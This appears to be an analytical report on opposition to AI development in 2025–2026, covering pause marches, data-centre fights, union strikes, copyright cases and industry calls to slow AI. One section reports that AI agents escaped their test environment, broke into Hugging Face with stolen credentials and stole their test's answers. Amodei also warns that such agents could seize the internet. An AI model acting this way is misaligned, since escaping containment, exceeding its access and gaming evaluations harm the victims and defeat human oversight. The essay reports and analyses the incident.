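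Adding the crowds together would also be misleading. Many people probably went to more than one London march, so the sum would count them more than once. Some people on the December march may oppose a particular data centre without wanting to pause the training of AI models. The few protests that attracted reporters cannot show how often smaller groups protested without coverage.

All of these crowds are small compared with those of large protest movements. Education International's *Educators join millions for day of mass protest against the Trump Administration* (2026) reports the organisers' claim that more than eight million people joined over 3,300 "No Kings" events in March 2026. That is about 2,400 people per event, more than twice the highest estimate for the London march in November. Even if the true total was half what the organisers claimed, the average No Kings event was larger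 than the largest march for an AI pause.

### Hunger strikes, blockades and a boycott

Some activists have tried tactics that need fewer people but are harder on each of them. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did. Trazzi's strike lasted about a week and Reichstadter's about a month.

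In Tilly's terms, a hunger strike shows commitment rather than numbers. It pressures a company only if the managers feel responsible for what happens to the striker or fear public blame. Neither company stopped its work. Hassabis later supported a pause in principle, which is close to what Trazzi had asked for, but there is no evidence that the hunger strike persuaded him. The strike's clearest result was to give Trazzi the demand for his marches.

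Stop AI's members blockaded OpenAI's offices as civil disobedience, openly breaking the law and accepting arrest. The group wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, and wants the US government to close OpenAI and every other company trying to build it. Blocking an office door inconveniences employees but does not interrupt a training run, because the chips are in data centres elsewhere. But an arrest can lead to a trial, where defendants may get to explain their reasons to a jury and the press.

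The group's most widely noticed moment came from the trial. In November 2025 the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, served Altman with a subpoena, an order to appear in court, while he was on stage at a public event. This drew a great deal of publicity for a group with so few members, but it did not bring a ban any closer.

The QuitGPT campaign, a boycott that began in early 2026, urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It started mainly as a protest against OpenAI's political ties, including a donation by its president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump super PAC. Tech Newsday reports that QuitGPT members joined the San Francisco march in March, so there is some overlap between the campaign and the people who want a pause.

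Other protesters doubt that boycotts work. The volunteer who covered the February march for Extinction Rebellion UK argued that AI companies get their value from Pentagon contracts and sovereign wealth funds, and that "none of their power depends on your subscription". This goes too far, since OpenAI earns a lot of money from subscribers. The volunteer makes a stronger point that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all have defence contracts, so a customer who objects to military work can't avoid it by switching between them.

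Switching from ChatGPT to a rival's chatbot may punish OpenAI for its politics, but it does not slow the industry down, because it gives the rival more money to train its next model. To slow development, people would have to use less AI altogether or persuade investors that demand was falling. Online pledges do not show whether this is happening, because people can sign them without having a subscription to cancel.

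### Violence and official warnings

The groups have mostly protested peacefully, but there have been two serious alarms. In the first, Sam Kirchner, the co-founder whom Stop AI had expelled, disappeared, and the group warned that he might be violent. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but there was no attack. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law, condemned the attack.

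Both responses are evidence that these organisations do not encourage violence. Stop AI broke the law in its own protests, yet it reported one of its founders when it thought people might be in danger. But no group can control everyone who hears its message. Safety campaigners tell the public that AI companies may kill everyone on Earth, and a person who believes this could decide that violence is justified. The campaigners argue that violence would be ineffective as well as wrong. Hurting an executive would not stop a training run, because colleagues and rival companies would continue the work, and it would make governments less willing to listen to peaceful protesters.

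American officials have begun to treat such attacks as part of a wider threat. *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, criticises US intelligence documents that warn of "anti-tech violent extremist activity" against data centres. It argues that officials and companies are grouping very different complaints, about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power, as extremism, and calls this a shortcut to silencing critics.

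Officials have good reason to prepare for attacks after someone firebombed an executive's home, and the phrase "violent extremist" does not, on its face, cover a peaceful march. Jacobin's concern is more persuasive about how police might use the category. Police have reason to investigate someone who threatens an employee, whatever the motive, but not a resident who speaks against a data centre at a public meeting. That resident could easily end up in the same file if investigators looked for hostility to technology instead of signs of planned violence.

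## How do the fights over data centres, jobs and copyright fit in?

Many more people have fought over data centres, jobs and copyright than have marched for a pause on AI training. Their campaigns may belong to the same pushback, because they often confront the same companies and can slow the same build-up. An AI company needs data centres, writing and pictures to train its models on, and employers who will buy the result. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) reports that opposition to AI was a key topic when Morgan Stanley's strategists met investors. The article also quotes the share prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, on the risk that public hostility could lead to restrictions or "unrest". Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so this does not mean that SpaceX expects either.

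The case for leaving these campaigns out is that many people in them want lower electricity bills, a better contract or payment for their work. They could get all of these without AI development slowing at all.

*From Rejection to Regulation*, a 2025 report by Can Simsek and Ayse Gizem Yasar, counts the fights over data centres, jobs and copyright as part of what it calls AI resistance. It maps this resistance across the creative industries, border control, medicine, universities, defence and environmental activism. In *AI resistance* (2025), a summary for the Berlin research institute HIIG, Simsek argues that these are not isolated incidents, because all of them question the pace and purpose of AI development and who holds power over it. The report finds five motives: economic worries, ethical objections, safety (mostly faulty medical diagnoses rather than human extinction), threats to democracy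 and damage to the environment.

The map shows how widespread the unease is, but its criteria for inclusion are loose. It includes the outcry over the algorithm that set British school-leavers' grades in 2020. Those students wanted fair grades, and most had probably never thought about the pace of AI development. Only one of the campaigns in the table below asks for AI development itself to slow down.

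| Campaign | Demand | Opponent | Organisers | Result by early December 2026 | Asks for slower AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peculiar, Missouri, 2024 | No data centre beside homes | The developer and city officials | Residents | Project blocked | No |
| Maine's bill, 2026 | A temporary halt to building centres over 20 megawatts | Developers | State legislators | Vetoed; new rules planned | No |
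| New York's bill, 2026 | A one-year halt to permits for large centres | Developers | State legislators and environmental groups | Passed but unsigned; governor ordered a narrower halt | No |
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill, 2026 | A national halt to building centres of 20 megawatts or more | AI companies | Two progressive members of Congress | Not passed | Yes |
| Hollywood writers' strike, 2023 | Limits on AI in scriptwriting, among other things | Studios | Writers Guild of America | Limits won | No |
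| Actors' and game performers' strikes, 2023–2025 | Consent and pay for digital copies of performers | Studios and games companies | The union SAG-AFTRA | Both won | No |
| Authors' lawsuit against Anthropic, 2024–2025 | Damages for copied books | Anthropic | Three authors and their lawyers | $1.5 billion settlement | No |
| UK copyright campaign, 2024–2026 | Permission and payment for training on creative work | UK government and AI companies | Musicians, authors and their unions | Government dropped its preferred plan | No |

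### How Peculiar stopped a data centre

Most American towns have a zoning code, which lists what people may build in each district. If the list for a district includes data centres, officials may have little power to refuse a plan that follows the rules. If it doesn't, the developer has to ask for a change, which elected officials have to vote on in public. Residents who oppose data centres therefore try to keep them off the list or have them removed from it.

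Peculiar is a city of about 6,000 people near Kansas City. *Peculiar Data Center* (Lewis, 2026) recounts that a large technology company, whose name residents never learned, approached the city's leaders in 2023. Mayor Doug Stark announced the project in January 2024 and promised jobs and tax revenue. The developer, Diode Ventures, wanted to spend $1.5 billion on a 504-acre site with up to seven buildings of 300,000 square feet each. According to DatacenterDynamics, the city added data centres to the permitted uses in its light industrial zone to accommodate the project.

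Residents put up yard signs and filled town meetings. Almost 1,000 people joined a Facebook group started by one resident, Chad Buck. Baxtel's *Diode Ventures* names the opposition group as "Don't Dump Data in Peculiar" and lists its complaints as noise, ugly views and falling property values. The company behind the project held meetings with residents, sometimes in their homes. When that failed to persuade them, it met privately with only the mayor and the city administrator. Diode said in its *Harper Road Technology Park Updates* that comparable projects had caused neither water shortages nor higher water rates. Even if true, this did not address the concern of a woman living across the street from the site, who said nobody would consider buying her house.

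The aldermen, the city's elected council, first sent the site's rezoning back to the planning commission. In October 2024 the commission split 3–3 and made no recommendation. On 21 October another 13 residents spoke against the project, and the aldermen voted unanimously to take data centres off the list. Bassett, in *Peculiar unanimously kills data center*, reports that one alderman accused city staff of comparing data centres to computer factories and leaving out how much power and water they use. Another apologised to the audience. The mayor blamed a "boisterous and ill-informed group". The aldermen then met in closed session to discuss litigation, since a developer who loses permission may sue.

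None of the residents whom Lewis and Bassett quote asked for slower AI. Buck did see the fight as bigger than his town, saying that big tech was "preying on small communities all over this country". But he asked the aldermen to start again with a proper plan for the city, a request that a developer with a better site could accept.

Other towns have less power to block data centres. In Edgerton, Kansas, the Dubai company DAMAC Digital wants to turn a warehouse into a data centre. The Johnson County Post's *Residents say ‘just deny’ latest data center plan* (2026) reports that the zoning code may leave the town unable to refuse. Lewis adds that Peculiar is largely white and middle class, and that poorer towns may find it harder to resist.

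Some residents have tried to replace the officials who approved data centres. Soon after the council in Festus, Missouri, approved one, voters removed all four council members who were up for re-election. Gizmodo reports that one of the winners attributed the uprising to "the way the deal was handled". In Wolcott, Indiana, Bart and Amy Snyder discovered that officials had approved a data centre 300 yards from their farmhouse. It would use more than four million gallons of water a day. The Snyders sued and paid for a campaign to unseat three officials.

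Mickle, in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, places the Snyders in "a growing national movement". The Snyders are Republicans who support President Trump, but Bart Snyder told Mickle that he would join forces with anyone who opposes data centres. This shows that people can ally across party lines, though the cause he names is opposing data centres, not AI. A Minnesota resident who opposed a data centre was more explicit, telling MPR News in *Data centers in Minnesota* (2026), "This is not an anti-technology conversation." He wanted his city to wait and learn from other places.

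### Counting the projects that opponents stopped

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. It counts American projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed and adds up the investment their developers had announced. Relae, which also tracks data-centre projects, has published a narrower count of cancellations.

| Period | Counter | What it counted | Projects | Announced value |
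|---|---|---|---|---|
| About two years to early 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | — | $64 billion |
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | — | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

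"Blocked or delayed" combines two different results. In the first of these periods, opponents had blocked only $18 billion of the $64 billion in projects, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The other $46 billion was for delayed projects, which developers might still build. Delays also have other causes. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) covers a forecast by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's data centres due in 2026 could be late, partly because electricity and grid equipment are scarce. A project that is short of power and faces local opposition could appear in both counts.

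The dollar values are uncertain too. Developers have reason to announce large sums when they are trying to win over a town, and a company that abandons one site may build the same project in the next county. Data Center Watch sells its list of projects, so most readers can't check it.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) described the surge early that year as a structural shift rather than a passing spike. The value of disrupted investment then fell by almost half in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Even so, opponents disrupted slightly more investment in those three months than the first count had found over about two years.

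Relae's figures are better evidence of success because a cancelled project will not go ahead at that site. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that the 16 cancellations were up from seven in the same months of 2025. Local governments refused seven of the projects and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five, and some may also have had commercial reasons.

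The number of opposition groups has grown even faster. Data Center Watch found 142 in its first count. Fortune (2026) reports a rise from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. Some of that increase could come from more thorough searching, and a group may be little more than a Facebook page. But the groups now cover 49 states, which would be hard to explain as the work of one hidden sponsor. President Trump has called the opposition a "China PR thing", but experts consulted by the fact-checkers at PolitiFact found this exaggerated.

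### From town halls to Congress

Some places now act before any developer arrives. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) gives the example of Harpersville, Alabama, which stopped data-centre construction for six months after developers approached its neighbours. Independence County, Arkansas, has a moratorium on building until 2031 because it is short of water. These places have evidently learned from others, but officials can copy a nearby county's rule without joining a campaign.

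National groups connect some of the local campaigns. In December 2025 the environmental group Food & Water Watch and more than 200 other organisations asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. On 18 July 2026, opponents held protests across the United States. Protesting on a shared date takes more co-ordination than a series of separate zoning fights, but a temporary coalition can manage it.

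In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium on building data centres. Its bill, LD 307, covered centres that would draw more than 20 megawatts, about as much as 16,000 American homes use on average. Officials would have used the time to study the centres' effects on the grid and communities (Governing, *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers*, 2026).

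Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Emails published later show that the developer of a project in the town of Jay had asked for local letters of support to give Mills "cover" (O'Connor, 2026, *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*). The emails show lobbying, but the letters may not have changed her decision.

Maine's opponents of data centres then went back to their towns, and on 3 November voters in eight of them approved bans (O'Connor, 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*). North Berwick's ban is permanent. Nine days later two Democratic legislators, Nicole Grohoski and Sophie Warren, announced a new plan to regulate data centres, which they will put to the legislature that took office on 2 December (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). Mills leaves office in January because of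 term limits, so her successor would decide whether to sign the plan into law.

New York has gone further. On 4 June, its Senate voted 44–16 and its Assembly 102–39 to stop issuing certain permits for large data centres for a year (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). Instead of signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on 14 July that pauses environmental permits for up to a year for projects of 50 megawatts or more (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026)). Supporters of the bill thought this too weak. They rallied for her signature on 2 December, when the bill had still not reached her, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

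Hochul's order is the first statewide halt on new hyperscale data centres, but New York is a small part of the industry. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* puts the New York–New Jersey market's operating capacity at 657 megawatts at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. The order applies to new permits, so the state's existing centres keep running. Food & Water Watch had proposed a three-year halt, and wants communities to use the time to learn about the dangers and press for permanent protections. It is worried about electricity bills, water and air.

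The federal bill is different because its sponsors do want to slow AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in March 2026 to halt construction of data centres of 20 megawatts or more until national safeguards are in place. When Sanders first called for such a halt, in December 2025, he said it would give democracy a chance to catch up with AI.

The 20-megawatt limit would cover data centres large enough to matter for training. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so a 20-megawatt centre could run around 14,000 of them. That many chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 200 days. But companies could keep training models in the centres they already have, or build new ones abroad. The bill would therefore slow the growth of computing power but not limit how anyone uses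 it.

Congress has not passed the bill. Planetizen reported in November that some leading House Democrats, including Jim McGovern, the party's senior member on the Rules Committee, were urging a national moratorium on new data centres.

### Strikes over AI

The Hollywood writers' strike began on 2 May 2023 and lasted 148 days. AI was one of several issues, along with pay and the number of writers on each show. The Writers Guild of America was striking against film and television studios, most of which do not develop AI models. Before the strike, the guild had asked for limits on AI, and the studios had offered an annual meeting to discuss new technology.

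The guild came out of the strike with much more than an annual meeting:

- A studio can't treat AI output as a writer's work or as source material, so it can't use a chatbot's draft to reduce someone's credit or pay.
- It has to tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.
- It can't require writers to use AI, though they may choose to if the studio agrees.

The guild reserved the right to object to AI training on its members' scripts but did not win a ban. The contract shows that organised workers can control how their employers use AI, but it does not limit how fast companies such as OpenAI develop new models.

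Actors struck for 118 days the same year and won rights to consent and payment when studios make digital copies of them. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, then called video game performers out on strike for almost 11 months, until June 2025, and won similar terms. In Britain, 99% of the members of the performers' union Equity who voted in a December 2025 ballot said they would refuse digital scanning on set unless they got better protection. The ballot only tested opinion, and Equity would have needed another before calling for industrial action.

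*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* finds that unions and professional bodies often act to defend the standards of their trade before AI has harmed their members. Unlike most letter-writers and marchers, they can also stop work until the employer agrees. But strikes work best against an employer, so unions tend to use them on contract issues.

Unions are also divided on data centres. The nurses' union joined the October 2026 walkout to "freeze" AI, whereas the union for plumbers and pipefitters, whose members help build data centres, has campaigned for more data centres to be built. Its president, Mark McManus, said New York's moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs". Any count of organised labour in the pushback therefore has to exclude the plumbers and pipefitters or count them against it.

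### Artists, authors and copyright

Artists and authors have mostly gone to court. In January 2023 three illustrators sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt over image generators trained on copied pictures. Many more suits have followed. The Contentious Politics of AI network lists suits from 2026 against Google by the radio presenter David Greene, who says the company imitated his voice, and against OpenAI by Nielsen's data company Gracenote.

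The largest result so far came from three authors who sued Anthropic on behalf of many others. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which American copyright law permits without the authors' consent. But he also ruled that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping a library of pirated copies. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. It had to destroy the pirated files but could keep selling its models. The settlement is about as much as Diode Ventures had planned to spend in Peculiar, so an AI company can treat it as a business expense.

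A ruling that training itself requires permission would matter much more. Companies might have to delay training runs while they negotiated licences, or retrain models without the disputed works. That could slow them down, at least for a while, although it would favour the companies with the most money for licences. In a similar case against Meta, decided the same week, the judge sided with the company because the authors had argued their case badly, but suggested that training on copyrighted books would often be illegal.

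British campaigners put pressure on the government instead. In December 2024 it proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. More than 1,000 musicians released an album of near-silence in protest, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted for amendments that would make companies disclose what they had used. The government defeated the amendments but had to promise Parliament a report. The Contentious Politics of AI network notes that people carried around a book called *Don't Steal This Book* at the London Book Fair in March 2026. Organisations representing writers, musicians, actors, illustrators and photographers also published a joint report, which is a sign of ties between the creative trades.

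Later that month the government said it no longer had a preferred option. The campaigners had stopped a change they feared, but they did not get a new law requiring companies to disclose their training data or pay for it. Existing British law also has limited reach. In 2025 Getty Images had to drop its main training claim against Stability AI because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. A company can therefore avoid British copyright law by training its models abroad, without slowing down.

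## What have people inside the AI companies asked for?

Some employees of AI companies have organised, though not always about the speed of development. In June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn" about AI (Robins-Early, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*). They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, and they wanted protection from retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). A right to warn wouldn't slow development by itself, but it could help outsiders learn about dangers and object to them.

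In early 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that OpenAI and Google were said to be negotiating for the work Anthropic had turned down. The signatories wanted their employers to refuse as well. They thought officials were playing the companies off against each other, a strategy they wrote "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

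This letter had a clear opponent and brought together employees of rival companies. But it was about military uses of AI, as the protests over Project Maven had been in 2018. Meeting its demands would not have required a company to delay training its next model.

### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees addressed the speed of AI development in *Pacing the Frontier*. They argued that once AI does most AI research, its abilities could grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them, so society may need more time. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone at once. Their only request was therefore that the US government support international work on the technical tools and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

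The signatories did not list the tools. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI suggested starting with American rules requiring companies to disclose what they are training and how they use new models internally. Governments would then need ways to check that other countries were keeping to a slowdown.

People could sign without favouring a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Three signatories at OpenAI held very different views. One, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Leo Gao wrote that people must co-ordinate a slowdown to survive. Micah Carroll thought governments might soon urgently want an internationally co-ordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban.

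Mowshowitz considers this vagueness a strength, because a stronger text would have attracted fewer people. Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but objected to its opening, which promises that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". He argued that engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse would not begin by describing how much it could improve people's commutes. His objection to the wording is reasonable, but his own position, that nobody should build superintelligence with present methods, would have driven away many of the people whose signatures made the statement news.

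### The break-in at Hugging Face

A week before the statement came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies. The break-ins involved the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. Nolan explains that the models found a previously unknown flaw that let them out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they took the answers to the test they were sitting. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

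OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm that the incident had reached that level.

The incident was probably only part of the reason for the employees' statement, despite the timing. On 4 June, seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had called for a globally co-ordinated way to pause AI after disclosing that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording, according to Axios, and rival companies normally need more than a week to agree on a text. The incident probably persuaded more people to sign. It also changed some people's minds about the remedy. Mowshowitz, for example, wrote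 that until the break-in he would have called a forced slowdown premature.

### Who signed

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. A copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Almost half the signatories (533) were from Anthropic, 330 were from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that the total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August.

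The signatories included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, also signed. Mowshowitz thought the absence of Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuous.

Senior people were more likely to sign than other staff. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. The DeepMind figure is probably slightly high, because he counted signatories from all over Google. The other 96% did not necessarily disagree. Some would not have heard of the statement on its first day, and many work in sales, recruitment or other jobs far from research.

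OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their employees risked less by signing it than the people who had asked for a right to warn. About a quarter of the signatories still chose to be anonymous.

OpenAI had also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter led by Microsoft and dated 24 July, which urged the US government not to restrict models that anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign. The letter is in tension with calls to limit AI, because a company can hold back a model that runs only on its own computers but can't recall one that thousands of people have copied. OpenAI could consistently support downloadable models today and a limit on much stronger ones later, but it would then have to explain where the limit should be.

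### Company heads call for a slowdown

The day after the employees' statement, Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked with White House officials about the "need" to slow AI development. Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must make their models more capable at a slower pace. His first reason was that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, which he thought was drastically speeding up progress. His second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which worried him because a more capable group of agents, equally willing to ignore its instructions, could do far more harm. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

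Three of Amodei's rivals backed him within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but added that the details needed work.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this straight away.
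- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

He was not joining the campaign for a pause. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training, and that slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared doing safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair criticism of a pause intended only for safety research, but the March 2023 letter also called for using the time to build regulators, track computing power and agree on audits, and much of that did not depend on stronger models. In 2026 the employees asked the government to start developing tools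 of this kind.

### Why each company wants a common rule

Axios describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting in its own interest, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table shows how one of two companies fares when each can either slow down or race. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
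|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

If the rival slows down, the company gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better either way, and the rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A 2-point penalty for racing would reduce the company's payoffs from racing to 2 and 0, making slowing down better whatever the rival does.

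The penalty works only if someone can tell which companies are racing, so Amodei wants evaluators inside every company. The companies may also need the government's permission to co-operate, because rivals can break competition law by agreeing to hold back their products.

The table makes the companies look more trapped than they are, since one with a comfortable lead can slow down a little without losing it. Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. He thinks American companies can slow down by about as much as their lead over China, but that Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed down more than that.

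### Amodei's plan for a law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with proposals for Congress. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

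The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one at an increasing pace. During the wait, researchers would have to use the previous model, so people would have time to examine the new one before it helped build its successor.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, but Altman had said in September that OpenAI would not do so in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

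The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about Amodei's plan. In September he compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said the plan was like slowing down to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) and repeated that the driver needs to stop the car.

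Some arithmetic supports him on the 14 days. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capability. Anthropic's own rule of 14 days per generation would then add up to 84 days, and the 60 to 90 days in the law Amodei proposes would add up to between 12 and 18 months. These are upper limits on the delay, because the previous model could continue the research during each wait. In his first essay Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. With six generations, the law might come close to that, but Anthropic's rule would not. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step.

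Anthropic has given up more with its other measure, delaying pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff moved to safety work. According to The Straits Times, the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay shows that a company can slow down alone, at least for six weeks.

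On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still thought a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, but do not say how many.

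### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, who leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. Sacks argued in November that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can afford, but a small company that adapts models for many customers can't.

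In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that, as the companies leading the field, they could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence. But he also told them to stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile, because an agreement between rivals not to build something is the kind of agreement the exemption would cover. Sacks prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. That would give them a reason to be careful, but no court can award damages after a disaster on the scale Amodei describes.

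The political scientist Dave Karpf makes a better case against Amodei, partly because he believes Amodei's worries are genuine. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators could stay independent. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because governments insist on it. Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic, doing similar work for perhaps a fifth of the pay, would eventually apply for a job there.

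Amodei's November plan addresses part of this, because evaluators would be backed by law. It doesn't settle who would pay them, and Anthropic would still have an interest in the outcome, since a company that is ahead when everyone slows down is likely to stay ahead. Amodei presented pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

A rule can help the company that asks for it and still make the public safer. The waiting period would restrict Anthropic as much as any other company, because the company with the best model has the most to gain from using it to build the next one. Fixed costs are a bigger problem, but Congress could reduce the problem by exempting small developers whose models pose little danger. If Anthropic then lobbied against the exemption, the accusation of regulatory capture would be much stronger.

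### Distrust the executives, believe the danger

Two days after Amodei's first essay, the digital rights group Fight for the Future responded to campaigners' new allies with a statement titled *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (Common Dreams, 2026). The group described the company heads as calling for a "pause", though Amodei had explicitly ruled out halting model training.

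Its advice is sensible. Executives who warn about their own products may know more about the danger than anyone else, but they also have more to gain from how governments respond. So the public should weigh the evidence about the danger, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, separately from the remedies the executives propose.

The company heads also promised less than protesters had been asking for. Stop the AI Race wants a conditional promise to pause, but Musk, Altman and Hassabis did not commit to anything that definite by backing Amodei's essay.

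### Can an opponent also be an ally?

Diani's definition of a movement requires a conflict with named opponents, and the company heads make the opponents harder to name. Amodei wants outside evaluators and a legal power to block dangerous training, as many safety campaigners do. But he opposes the open-ended pause that PauseAI wants, and his company trains the models PauseAI wants to stop. So he can be an ally when Congress debates evaluators and an opponent when it debates a ban. Coalitions can handle this easily because their members need to agree only on one goal, but campaigners who march on his company's offices would find it harder to build a shared identity with him.

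*Pacing the Frontier* is not directed at any opponent. Its signatories blame competition, ask the government for help and have their employers' approval. In Diani and Bison's scheme, this is consensus rather than conflict. "We Will Not Be Divided" is closer to what a movement does, because its signatories named the Pentagon as their opponent and openly appealed to solidarity between employees of different companies.

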